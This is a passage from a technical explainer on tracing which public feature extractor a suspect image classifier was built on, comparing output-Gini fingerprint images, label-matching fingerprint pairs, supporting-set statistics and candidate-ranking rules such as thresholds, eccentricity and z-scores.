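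The exact scores also need caution, because several for 17-class suspects are above 0.96, although the ordinary Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.941 with 17 classes. Wang and colleagues don't give a formula. They may have used the corrected version for that chart, but the median of 0.941 for ordinary pictures fits the uncorrected one better. The correction only multiplies scores by 17/16, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0.058 and 0.443. But an investigator who wants a cut-off accurate to the second decimal place should set it with her own software, on suspects whose source she knows.

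### A suspect with an uneven bias

None of the seven suspects had an uneven bias, so the tests don't cover that case. Suppose a five-class suspect has the bias (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the investigator has a perfect fingerprint image for its true source. The features are then zero, and softmax turns the bias into a probability of 0.649 for the first class and 0.088 for each of the others. The output's Gini coefficient is 0.649 − 0.2, or about 0.45.

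At a cut-off of 0.1 she rejects the true source. She might not even rank it first, since the lowest wrong score for Google's five-flower suspect was only just above 0.406. A much smaller bias would also fail the cut-off. With five classes, the top probability has to stay below 0.3 to pass, and it reaches 0.3 once the first entry of the bias exceeds the others by 0.54. That bias matches training data in which one class supplies 30% of the pictures and the other four supply 17.5% each, and many real collections are less even.

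The bias is likely to follow the data. When the features carry no signal, the suspect gives the same answer to every picture. The blog post *bias initialization* (2023) explains that the constant answer with the lowest training loss is the list of class frequencies.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether trained networks behave this way. Kang and colleagues computed what a network would output if the features at one of its last layers were zero, which is what a fingerprint image is meant to produce. This output was close to the best constant answer. For their ordinary classifiers, this is weak evidence about uneven biases, because one of the two datasets, CIFAR-10, has exactly 6,000 pictures per class, and the other is nearly as even.

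In the same experiment, Kang and colleagues also trained a different kind of network to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, which is far from even. Here too, the network's constants came close to the best constant prediction, so training does produce uneven constants when the best prediction is uneven. But Kang and colleagues trained the whole network, and a new last layer on a frozen extractor may not follow the class frequencies as closely.

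If the investigator knows roughly how common each class is, she can compare the suspect's answer with those shares instead of with equal probabilities for every class. For example, a wildlife service that receives mostly pictures of deer should answer "deer" when the features are zero. If she doesn't know the shares, ten nearly identical answers to one candidate's images are still weak evidence for that candidate. The evidence is stronger if noise and other candidates' images get clearly different answers.

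### A suspect that is unsure about every strange picture

The opposite error is to accept candidates unrelated to the suspect. Fingerprint images don't resemble anything in the suspect's training data, and some classifiers give a nearly flat answer to any unfamiliar image. If seven candidates score 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, all pass the cut-off. In a closed pool, the investigator would name the first candidate, but the difference between 0.03 and 0.04 may be due to chance.

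Kang and colleagues found that this tendency is common. They trained image and text classifiers on eight datasets and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by unfamiliar writers. They measured the difference by training a small model to tell each test set apart from the training data. The more a test set differed, the closer the networks' outputs came to the best constant answer, which gives every class the same probability when the classes are evenly sized.

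They traced the effect to the features. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to the directions in which the features of training images lie, and unfamiliar images have more of their features in other directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the biases determine most of the output. A fingerprint image is supposed to have this effect only on suspects built on its source model. If every unfamiliar image has it, a low output Gini is no longer evidence for any candidate source.

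*Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts networks that fall back on a constant output with networks whose outputs become more extreme as the input moves away from the training data. It argues that falling back on a constant is in some respects more dangerous, because a moderate answer arouses less suspicion. The same problem arises here. A suspect that becomes unsure on strange pictures gives wrong candidates a misleadingly low Gini, while one that becomes overconfident correctly gives them a high one.

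It isn't clear how often this would spoil a real test. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs, pictures optimised to mislead a network, as an exception to their pattern. Fingerprint images are also optimised, although they target a different network and needn't look like real photographs. In the 2018 tests, all 42 averages for wrong candidates were at least 0.443, so those seven suspects were not unsure about strange pictures in general. But all seven were convolutional networks, and five had the same 17 flower classes, so another suspect may well behave differently, and the investigator has to check it.

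A suspect can also have both problems. If its bias is uneven and it relies on that bias for every strange picture, every candidate scores about the same high value, such as 0.45, so the true source appears to be missing from the pool.

### Controls

An investigator can catch most of these errors by sending the suspect pictures for which she already knows the correct test result.

Ordinary photographs from the suspect's own task should score high. In Wang and colleagues' tests, they never scored below 0.648. But the maximum score depends on the number of classes, and with two classes even a fully confident answer scores only 0.5, so the scores should be compared with the maximum for the suspect's number of classes. If ordinary photographs score low, the classifier may be poor, or the service may flatten its probabilities before returning them. In either case, a low score for a fingerprint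 image means little.

Noise shows how the suspect responds to pictures without recognisable content. Random pixels are the simplest choice, but plain grey squares and scrambled photographs are worth adding because the suspect may respond differently to each. A low Gini for all of them is a sign that the suspect gives uncertain answers to strange pictures in general. A high Gini is only partly reassuring, because random noise differs statistically from a fingerprint image.

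Fingerprint images of unrelated models make a closer comparison. The investigator picks a model that can't be the source, such as one released after the suspect went online or one she trained herself and never published. She makes ten images for it in exactly the same way as for the real candidates, so they share any oddities the search produces. If they score as low as the best candidate's images, she has no match. Several unrelated models are better than one, since a single model might happen to resemble the source. Ideally, they should have the same kind of architecture as the candidates.

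She should also check that her fingerprint images work. For each candidate, she can freeze the extractor, train a new last layer with about as many classes as the suspect has, and run the images through the resulting classifier. Training only the last layer takes little compute. If this known match doesn't score low, a high score from the suspect doesn't rule out that candidate.

| Ordinary photographs | Noise and unrelated fingerprints | Candidates' fingerprints | Likely explanation |
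|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low for one candidate | That candidate is the source |
| High | Low | Low for all | The suspect is unsure about strange pictures, and the test can't identify the source |
| High | High | High for all | The source is missing from the pool, the bias is uneven, or retraining has changed the features |
| Low | Low | Low for all | The classifier is poor, or the service flattens its probabilities |

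Known matches with deliberately uneven training data can help with the third row. They show how high the true source could score if the suspect's classes were as unequal as the investigator thinks.

The controls also reveal some effects of the service itself. Even moderate noise of the kind Chen and colleagues describe can make the investigator miss a match. Suppose a five-class suspect gives a flat answer, and the service shifts two probabilities up by 0.05 and two down by 0.05. The output Gini rises from 0 to 0.12, above the cut-off. Averaging the Gini over ten images doesn't help, because the noise makes each answer look less even. If the service adds fresh noise every time, the investigator can send the same image repeatedly and average the probabilities before computing the Gini. The earlier warning about averaging doesn't apply here, because the image stays the same and only the noise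 varies.

A service may also return probabilities for only the top three classes. The investigator should then divide the remaining probability equally among the missing classes. If she enters zeros for them, a flat answer from a five-class suspect becomes three equal values and two zeros, which has a Gini of 0.4 instead of 0 once she rescales the values to add up to 1. Dividing equally is safe for flat answers, which matter most, because a missing class can't have more probability than the third one listed. If the top three are each at 0.2, the other two must be at 0.2 as well. She still needs to know how many classes the suspect has and to see at least some of its probabilities.

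## Matching by top label alone

For services that return only a label, Chen and colleagues use fingerprint pairs instead of the output Gini. A suspect built on the candidate should give both pictures in a pair the same label, because the pictures have nearly the same features.

### Making a fingerprint pair

The investigator starts with an ordinary picture x, such as a photograph of an aeroplane. Using the candidate's feature extractor T, she searches for a second picture x′:

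x′ = the picture z that minimises ‖T(z) − T(x)‖, with every pixel value between 0 and 255

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of features. The search is the same as for a fingerprint image, except that the target is the features of x instead of a list of zeros.

If the suspect uses this candidate's extractor with its layers frozen, the suspect's new layers receive nearly the same features for both pictures and should give nearly the same output, whatever they compute from those features. An uneven bias or a second new layer can make the output Gini unreliable, but it doesn't undermine this method. The features don't have to reach zero, so the method also suits transformers.

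Small differences in the features can still change the label near a decision boundary, so even the true source will miss some matches. In the toy suspect from the earlier sections, an input x with features (0.5, 1) has logits 1.02, 0.99 and 0.5, so its label is class 1. If the search ends at (0.48, 1), the logits are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.52, and the label is class 2.

The search and the rounding of pixel values leave such differences, so Chen and colleagues check each pair before using it. They run both pictures through the complete candidate, including its original last layer. If the top labels differ, they discard x′ and make a new one. The check doesn't require querying the suspect.

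Neuroscientists use almost the same procedure to study what networks ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a network's internal values matched those for a natural image or sound. They called the results "model metamers" and required the network to give each one the same label as the original. They also required the internal values to agree far better than those of two randomly chosen training examples. An investigator could borrow this stricter check, because two pictures can share a top label while their features still differ noticeably.

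Their results help explain why a pair is specific to its candidate. When they matched a late stage of a network, the images often looked like noise, and people asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance. Other networks also failed to recognise most of the images that people failed to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports the same pattern for ordinary networks, with other networks' accuracy on such images falling sharply when the images came from a late layer. A suspect built on a different source is therefore unlikely to classify x′ as an aeroplane, even if it classifies x as one.

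Feather and colleagues were able to make the images more recognisable by changing a network's training or architecture. Other networks would probably recognise those images too, so a candidate trained or built that way may produce pairs that match on unrelated suspects.

### Counting the matches

The investigator makes N pairs for each candidate and sends both pictures of every pair to the suspect. A pair matches if the two answers are the same. The candidate's match proportion is:

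P = (number of matching pairs) / N

In a closed pool, she names the candidate with the highest match proportion.

A wrong candidate's pairs will sometimes match by chance. If the suspect has c classes and its two answers are independent and evenly spread, the chance of a match is 1/c, which is 50% for two classes and 1% for a hundred. A given match proportion is therefore much stronger evidence that the candidate is the source when the suspect has many classes.

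### The test on 126 suspects

Chen and colleagues used seven public models as candidates: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet trained by different organisations. They built suspects from each model on six datasets. One has two classes, dogs and cats. MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and STL10 (both objects and animals) have ten classes each, and CIFAR100 has a hundred. The sixth, CelebA, contains photographs of faces, and the suspects built on it return 40 yes-or-no attributes instead of one label.

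Each combination of model and dataset produced three suspects, each with a different set of new layers trained on top of the frozen extractor, for a total of 7 × 6 × 3 = 126. All of them had at least two new layers, a case the output Gini was not designed for.

The experiment used 100 pairs for each candidate, made from everyday photographs in VOC-Segmentation, a public collection that had no overlap with the training data. For all 126 suspects, the candidate with the highest match proportion was the true source, and the method distinguished even between the two AlexNets.

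The margins varied widely. VGG19's pairs scored 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08 on the three CIFAR100 suspects built from VGG16, but 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86 on the three dogs-and-cats suspects built from the same model. VGG16's pairs still scored higher, but an investigator who had tested only VGG19 might have taken 0.86 as proof that VGG19 was the source.

These results also assume that the investigator knows how many of the source's layers the developer copied. If she doesn't, Chen and colleagues suggest making pairs at several depths and testing them from shallowest to deepest. If the developer copied only the first part of the network, pairs made within that part should match and deeper ones should not. She stops at the first depth where no candidate scores high enough to be named, and keeps the candidate from the depth before it.

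They divided each extractor into blocks of layers and tried this on suspects that lacked the source's final blocks. They again identified all 126 sources when the last block was missing, but only 83 (65.87%) when the last two were missing. To match the simple features of early layers, x′ has to keep visible parts of the original picture, such as the outline of the aeroplane, which other networks can also recognise.

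*FIT-Print* (2025), a later paper on verifying ownership, excludes transfer learning from its label-only tests because detecting such suspects is "still an open problem". That assessment is too pessimistic for a frozen extractor in a closed pool, where the investigator only has to rank the candidates. Verification is harder because she has to judge one model's score on its own, and the wrong model can score 0.86.

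### How many queries it takes

Each pair needs two queries, so the total number of queries is 2 × pairs × candidates. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer pairs, and also with pairs whose first picture was random noise.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries, seven candidates | Accuracy, starting from photographs | Accuracy, starting from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% | 19.84% |
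| 2 | 28 | 61.11% | 29.37% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% | 42.06% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% | 50.79% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.62% | 57.14% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 62.70% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65.08% |

A random guess among seven candidates would be right 14.3% of the time. With one pair, every candidate scores either 0 or 1, so several often tie for first place. Ten pairs separate most candidates. Suspects with more classes need fewer pairs. On the CIFAR100 suspects, accuracy was above 80% with ten pairs.

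The investigator can save queries by using the same photographs for every candidate, because she then sends each photograph only once. With seven candidates and 100 pairs for each, she sends 100 photographs and 700 optimised pictures, which takes 800 queries instead of 1,400. Fu and colleagues, who also count matching labels when the suspect is a classifier, share photographs in this way. They use ten photographs and make five optimised pictures from each one for every candidate.

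The researchers also checked whether the suspect's new layers affect the result. On two suspects, the scores hardly changed as the number of new layers varied from one to four. They also retrained the new layers five times for each of 18 combinations of extractor and dataset, and 16 combinations gave the same outcome at least four times out of five. The outcome thus depends mainly on the extractor, as the method requires.

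### Labels compared with probabilities

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with the output Gini under the conditions the output Gini requires, which are access to class scores and suspects with a single new layer on a frozen extractor. On 42 such suspects, one for each combination of source and dataset, matching labels became competitive when it used more than ten pairs per candidate.

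Ten pairs take 20 queries per candidate, twice as many as the ten fingerprint images that Wang and colleagues used. The extra queries are a small burden for a test that doesn't need probabilities. If the service does return probabilities, the investigator can usefully run both tests, because they fail for different reasons. An uneven bias spoils only the output Gini, while a suspect that gives every strange picture the same confident label makes only the matching test misleading for wrong candidates.

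### False matches

Suppose a suspect classifier labels every picture "1". Both pictures in every pair then get the same label, so every candidate has a match proportion of 1. These matches don't help identify the source, because the suspect would give any picture the same label.

Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this in a working classifier. A digit classifier built on VGG19 gave matching labels to 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. They suggest that the pictures, especially the optimised ones, were meaningless as inputs to the classifier, which sometimes put two of them in the same class even though their features were very different.

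Starting from noise makes this worse because the first picture is meaningless too. Most of the noise received one label, so wrong candidates scored nearly as well as the true source, and accuracy stayed at 65.08% even with 100 pairs. Kang and colleagues found that networks fall back on a constant output for unfamiliar inputs, which likely explains the repeated label.

It helps to start from pictures that receive varied labels from the suspect. Chen and colleagues identified all 126 sources when they started from photographs of faces. With handwritten digits they identified 121, including the source of every digit classifier. An investigator who knows the suspect's task should therefore use pictures from that task. If she doesn't know it, she can first send varied photographs and keep those that receive different labels.

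### The supporting set

To guard against false matches, Chen and colleagues ignore the most common label among the matching pairs and call the remaining matches the supporting set. If 40 pairs match, 30 of them on "1", six on "7" and four on "3", the supporting set has ten members. The supporting set is empty for the suspect that always outputs "1".

The investigator accepts the best candidate only if its supporting set has at least ⌈log₂(1/α)⌉ members, where α is the intended risk of accepting a result from a "random classifier" and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.01, log₂(100) is about 6.64, so the supporting set needs at least seven members. If it has fewer, she sends more pairs and tries again until she reaches her query limit.

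A suspect with two classes needs at least 14 matches to pass, because the dropped label must occur at least as often as the other one. With ten or more classes, eight matches can be enough.

| Starting pictures, 100 pairs per candidate | Right source named | Passed the test | Right but held back | Wrong and held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 126 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | 126 | 122 | 4 | 0 |
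| Handwritten digits | 121 | 114 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 82 | 41 | 41 | 44 |

Across the four kinds of starting picture, the test withheld all 49 wrong answers, along with 52 right ones, so every result that passed was right. The test is stricter when there are few pairs. With ten pairs from everyday photographs, it accepted 32 results and withheld 94, 88 of which were right. In slides for the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Chen and colleagues describe most results from few queries as "invalid" because a result can name the right model on too little evidence.

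Some of Fu and colleagues' results have the same problem. For three of their food classifiers, they identified the right extractor from only three, two and one matches out of 50, while every other candidate had none. None of these three results would pass the supporting-set test. In the last case, their rule would have named a different candidate if the single match had gone to it instead.

### The proof

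The argument for seven starts from how often a random classifier gives each label. Let p₁ be the probability of its most likely label, p₂ that of the next, and so on. Then p₂ is at most 1/2, because p₁ is at least as large and their sum is at most 1. Likewise, p₃ is at most 1/3, and p_k is at most 1/k.

Now take the suspect's labels for the ordinary pictures as given. Assume that each optimised picture gets its label independently, with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The probability of the exact sequence of labels for the optimised pictures is then a product with one factor per pair. No factor is greater than 1, so leaving some out can only make the product larger. Chen and colleagues leave out the factors for pairs that don't match and for matches on the most likely label. If K matches remain, each contributes a factor of at most 1/2, which gives:

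probability of the sequence ≤ (1/2)^K

This is at most α when K is at least log₂(1/α).

The investigator doesn't know which label is most likely, so she drops the most frequent label among the matches. If this isn't the most likely label, it occurred at least as often as the most likely one. K is then at least as large as the supporting set, so the bound still holds.

Chen and colleagues add a sharper version that uses 1/3, 1/4 and so on for the rarer labels. Four supporting matches on four different labels give 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/120, which is below 0.01. A varied supporting set can therefore pass with fewer than seven matches.

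### Where the proof falls short

The proof bounds the probability of one exact sequence of labels. The investigator needs the probability that a random classifier would produce seven or more supporting matches in any arrangement, which can be far larger. For example, any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely unlikely, even though tossing a coin 100 times always produces some sequence.

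Suppose a classifier picks between two labels at random, independently and with equal probability. Among 100 pairs, about 25 match on the first label and 25 on the second. Dropping the matches on the more frequent label usually leaves more than 20. The classifier therefore passes almost every time, even though α was supposed to limit this to 1%.

The threshold also does not depend on the number of pairs. If the two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a pair will match on the rarer label by chance about once in 100 pairs. The supporting set will typically have about one member with 100 pairs, which fails the test, and about ten with 1,000 pairs, which passes. Sending more pairs until the test succeeds therefore makes a random classifier more likely to pass.

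A shuffling test corrects for both problems. The investigator keeps the suspect's labels for the ordinary pictures in order, shuffles its labels for the optimised pictures among the pairs, and counts the matches again. She repeats this many times and checks how often a shuffled count is at least as high as the real one. If the suspect always outputs "1", every shuffle gives the same count, so the matches provide no evidence.

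Suppose instead that the suspect answers "1" to 90 of the 100 ordinary pictures and "7" to the other ten, and gives the same totals for the optimised pictures. Shuffling gives about 82 matches on average. If the real count is 98, nine of the ten optimised pictures labelled "7" belong to ordinary pictures also labelled "7", which would hardly ever happen by chance.

Shuffling still relies on the assumption of independence, which is harder to defend. Chen and colleagues call a classifier "random" if its weights have no relation to the task. Such a classifier always gives the same picture the same label. Its labels for the original and optimised pictures are therefore independent only if the two pictures share nothing that it could detect.

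The two pictures in a pair may well have something in common, because the investigator made one from the other. A suspect might, for example, label bright pictures "1" and dark ones "2". If the search preserves brightness, almost every pair will then match, with matches on both labels, whichever candidate she made it for. The outlines that survive in pairs made from early layers could have the same effect. Optimised pictures can also resemble one another because they come from the same search, in which case 100 pairs provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

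### A random classifier is not an independently trained one

Passing the test rejects the hypothesis that the suspect is a random classifier, but not the hypothesis that it was trained independently of the candidate. A digit classifier trained from scratch has no source, but if both pictures in each pair still show a recognisable digit, it can give matching labels for many different digits and pass easily.

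Real random classifiers also vary widely. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave pictures of dogs and cats to small untrained networks. Networks of one common design usually put nearly all the pictures in one class, while networks of another usually split them about evenly. The supporting-set test handles the first kind well, since dropping one label removes almost every match. The second kind resembles the example with two equally likely labels, which passes almost every time.

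Francazi and colleagues found the same tendency to favour one class in pre-trained networks whose last part is untrained. Such a network counts as random under the test, even though its extractor is copied from a source model. Whether a classifier is random or properly trained therefore does not establish whether it derives from the candidate.

The supporting set is most useful for checking whether the suspect's answers vary enough to compare the candidates, but it can't establish that the best candidate is the source. Chen and colleagues report results for it only on the 126 suspects whose source was in the pool, so their perfect results don't show how often an unrelated classifier would pass.

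## Comparing scores across the candidates

Whichever test the investigator runs, she gets one score per candidate and has to name one candidate as the source, or none. Suppose she has tried seven candidates on a ten-class suspect, with 100 fingerprint pairs for each. She might get any of these three lists of match proportions (the share of pairs in which the suspect gives both inputs the same label).

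| List | Match proportions, highest first |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 |
| B | 0.95, 0.94, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| C | 0.95, 0.86, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60 |

She hopes to see list A when the suspect has a frozen copy of one candidate's extractor. In list B, two candidates score almost equally well. In list C, every candidate scores high, perhaps because the suspect gives many strange pictures the same label.

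### Taking the best score

The simplest rule is to name the candidate with the best score. Chen and colleagues identified all 126 sources in their closed-pool test this way. Wang and colleagues likewise pick the candidate with the lowest output Gini coefficient.

The rule selects the first candidate in all three lists, although the strength of the evidence varies widely. In list B, the winner leads by one pair out of 100. If the pairs are independent, chance typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 0.03, so a fresh set of pairs could easily reverse the order. In list C, the lead is 0.09, a little over twice the difference that chance typically produces in that list.

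In an open pool the rule has a worse fault, because it names a wrong model whenever the true source is missing.

### A threshold for "none of these"

She can avoid some of these errors by naming the best candidate only if its score passes a threshold. For the output Gini, this is the cut-off of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues suggest. For match proportions, Chen and colleagues name no candidate if the highest one is below

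τ = max(1.5/c, 0.3)

where c is the suspect's number of classes. This gives 0.75 for two classes, 0.5 for three, 0.375 for four and 0.3 for five or more.

The term 1.5/c, where c is the number of classes, keeps the threshold above 1/c, the rate of chance matches. Chen and colleagues multiply 1/c by a number above 1 and at most 2, because 2 already puts the threshold at 1 for a two-class suspect. But with 100 classes, 1.5/c is only 0.015, so two chance matches in 100 pairs would exceed it.

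They therefore set the minimum of 0.3 by experiment. For each of the seven candidates, they trained five suspects on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They picked three candidates at random as the pool, tested the suspects, and repeated this 20 times. Since they knew every suspect's source, they could check how each possible minimum affected the results. With a minimum of 0.3, the test named a candidate often when the source was in the pool and rarely when it was not.

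In the open-pool test, the right answer was always "none". The rule wrongly named a candidate for 5 of the 18 suspects (28%) built on GoogLeNet, a public model left out of the pool, and for 5 of the 36 (14%) trained from scratch. With five errors in each group, the difference could be due to chance, though GoogLeNet suspects might be expected to be harder because GoogLeNet learned from the same photographs as the candidates.

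The threshold is probably least safe for suspects with few classes. If VGG16 had been missing from the pool, VGG19's pairs would have passed the two-class threshold of 0.75 on two of the three dogs-and-cats suspects built from VGG16. VGG19's pairs scored far below 0.3 on VGG16's suspects with 100 classes.

All seven candidates in list C pass the threshold too, so the investigator needs to know how high a model unrelated to the suspect would score. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure this directly instead of fixing a threshold. They send random prompts to the suspect and the candidate, both language models, and count how often both continue with the same word or word fragment. They then repeat this with the suspect and several control models that aren't its source. They accept the candidate only if the suspect agrees with it significantly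 more often than with every control. On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the derivations they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones.

An investigator with an image classifier can run controls like those for the output Gini, using fingerprint pairs made for unrelated models. If those pairs also score around 0.9, the 0.95 in list C is poor evidence.

### The candidate Gini

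Another approach is to compare all the candidates' scores and see how far the best one stands out. One measure of this is the candidate Gini, which applies the Gini formula to the candidates' match scores instead of the suspect's class probabilities. It is high when a few candidates account for most of the total score.

A low output Gini marks the source, whereas a high candidate Gini shows that the scores are concentrated in a few candidates. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues use the candidate Gini to choose a source. An investigator who wants to compute it from output Gini values should first subtract each value from 1, so that a better match gets a higher score. Otherwise the true source has one low score among six high ones, which gives a low candidate Gini even though one candidate stands out.

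The candidate Gini is about 0.52 for list A and 0.08 for list C. List B has two leading candidates, but its Gini is 0.51, almost the same as list A's. The measure therefore shows that the score is concentrated, but not whether it is concentrated on one candidate.

Three of the properties that Hurley and Rickard require of such a measure cause further problems here. One is that multiplying every score by the same number leaves the measure unchanged. If the investigator divides every score in list A by ten, the best score is 0.095, about what a ten-class suspect would give by chance, but the candidate Gini is still 0.52. She therefore also needs an absolute threshold.

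Adding a positive constant to every score lowers the candidate Gini, and chance matches have roughly this effect. Suppose the true source scores 0.95 and the six wrong candidates score exactly at chance. With ten classes, the wrong candidates score 0.1 and the candidate Gini is 0.47. With two classes, they score 0.5 and the candidate Gini falls to 0.10, even though the true source still has clearly the highest score.

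Adding candidates that score zero raises the candidate Gini. If the investigator adds seven such candidates to list C, its candidate Gini rises from 0.08 to 0.54, higher than list A's, even though she has learned nothing new about the suspect. She therefore shouldn't compare values from pools of different sizes or makeup.

### Eccentricity

Chen and colleagues use a different measure, eccentricity, which compares the best score with the second best:

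eccentricity = (best − second best) / standard deviation of all the scores

| List | Best score | Lead over second | Candidate Gini | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| A divided by ten | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Eccentricity separates list A from list B, which the candidate Gini could not do. However, it also does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so dividing them by ten leaves list A's value at 2.8. The division does shrink the first candidate's plain lead over the second. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this lead to measure confidence.

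Chen and colleagues use eccentricity to judge how confident to be, but still choose the source by the highest match proportion and the threshold. Eccentricity rose, on average, as they sent more pairs, and was higher for suspects with many classes.

Eccentricity comes from privacy research, where it was used to decide whether to accept a match. *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* describes how to find a person among 480,189 anonymous Netflix subscribers using a few films the person had rated. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the right record was often missing, as in an open pool. The method accepted the best-scoring record only if its eccentricity was above 1.5. When the researchers deleted the true record and ran the search again, the method usually reported correctly that there was no match. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009),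 which Chen and colleagues cite for eccentricity, applies the same kind of cut-off to matching accounts across two networks.

A cut-off of 1.5 would accept list A and reject lists B and C, but it doesn't carry over well to small pools. One high score hardly affects the standard deviation of hundreds of thousands of records, but it accounts for most of the standard deviation when there are only seven candidates. Even a perfect result, with one candidate at 1 and six at 0, has an eccentricity of only 2.86. With two candidates, eccentricity is useless because the standard deviation is always half the gap between the two scores, so the result is 2 whether the scores are 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.51 and 0.50.

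An investigator with a handful of candidates can use eccentricity to spot a list like B, but she should also check how many more matches the top candidate has than the runner-up. If the top candidate fails only because another is close behind, she has two possible sources rather than none.

### Inferring the encoder behind a service

Fu and colleagues made a measure of this kind their decision rule. They wanted to find which encoder, their word for a feature extractor, an online service uses. For each candidate they subtract the average of all the candidates' scores and divide by the standard deviation:

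z = (candidate's score − average score) / standard deviation

If exactly one candidate has z above 1.7, the method identifies it as the source. Otherwise, it identifies none. The threshold was set at 1.7 because a wrong candidate would exceed it only 4.45% of the time if wrong candidates' scores were normally distributed. That rate applies to each candidate separately, so the chance that at least one wrong candidate exceeds the threshold grows with the number of candidates.

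The paper's formula divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation. In list A, the best candidate has a z of 2.26 and passes the rule. In list B, the top two candidates have 1.48 and 1.45, and neither passes. In list C, the best candidate has 1.72 and just passes, even though the second candidate scored 0.86, because the rule compares the best candidate with the average, not with its nearest rival.

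The largest possible z for a pool of n candidates is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.04 for six candidates and 1.5 for four. The rule therefore can't identify a source model when there are four or fewer candidates.

The 16 right answers out of 18 mentioned earlier came from this rule, with six candidates and 50 pairs for each. The rule named no candidate for the other two classifiers, both trained on photographs of house numbers. For one, the true source led with 15 matches to 12, but its z was only 1.54. For the other, the true source came last with three matches, while the wrong candidates had between nine and twelve. Always naming the candidate with the best score would have given 17 right answers and one wrong one, instead of 16 right and none wrong.

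Fu and colleagues also removed the true source from the pool for the six classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The rule correctly selected no candidate in five cases but selected a wrong one in the sixth, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that the attack never does this. In the sixth case, one candidate matched on one pair out of 50 and the other four matched on none. That single match gave it a z of 1.79, the highest possible with five candidates.

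They report this experiment only for CIFAR-10, but their published scores allow the same calculation for the other twelve classifiers. It gives one more error: when the ResNet-50 behind a food classifier is removed from the candidates, the rule selects another company's ResNet-50 on the basis of four matches out of 50.

A threshold of 0.3 would have prevented both errors, since the wrong candidates scored only 0.02 and 0.08, but it would also have withheld six of the 16 right answers. Chen and colleagues set this threshold for pairs made with full access to the candidates' weights. Fu and colleagues could only estimate the gradients, and their pairs match less often even for the true source. An investigator who makes her pairs differently should therefore set her own threshold, using suspects whose source she knows.

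A fixed threshold can also be far too low. Fu and colleagues tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with seven closely related encoders as candidates. They had LLaVA rate the similarity of the two pictures in each pair from 0 to 1. The true encoder's pairs averaged 0.73 and the other encoders' pairs averaged between 0.57 and 0.66, so a threshold of 0.3 would have accepted all seven. The candidate Gini is only about 0.04, but the true encoder had a z of 1.88, and the rule identified it correctly. When they removed it from the pool, the best remaining candidate reached 1.52, and the rule selected none.

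### Nearly identical candidates

A list like B can arise when two candidates are closely related. Tests on pools of clearly different models show little about how often this happens. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) makes this criticism of research on tracing text to language models, where most studies assume a closed pool and report a single accuracy figure.

Two candidates that share a design aren't necessarily hard to separate. VGG16 and VGG19 are very similar networks, with 16 and 19 layers, but their developers trained them separately. Wang and colleagues found output Gini values of 0.011 and 0.042 when the fingerprint images came from the suspect's true source, and 0.941 and 0.964 when they came from the other VGG model. The scores also separated the two InceptionV3 releases and the two AlexNets, even though the models in each pair have the same architecture.

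Telling a model from a fine-tuned version of it is much harder. Chen and colleagues tested this with backdoored models, which an auditor would particularly want to detect. They made a backdoored version of each of three public models by training it further, which gave six candidates. They then built 27 suspects on the backdoored versions and 27 on the clean ones. The test identified the exact source of 19 suspects built on backdoored models and 15 built on clean ones.

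Picking among the six candidates at random would give four or five right answers in each group. Always identifying the right pair of versions, then tossing a coin to choose between them, would give 13 or 14. The result for the clean suspects is barely better than that, so the test may identify the right pair without reliably showing whether the suspect comes from the backdoored version. That second question matters more to an auditor, and a slightly higher score for the clean version is not enough reason to clear a suspect.

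She can report both candidates instead of choosing one. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a method that returns a set of possible sources, which may be empty. They compare the suspect's answers with every candidate's on the same prompts and test whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. They shuffle the scores among the candidates many times, separately for each prompt, and check how often the closest candidate in the shuffled data stands out as much as the closest one in the real data. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, they move the closest candidate into the set and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

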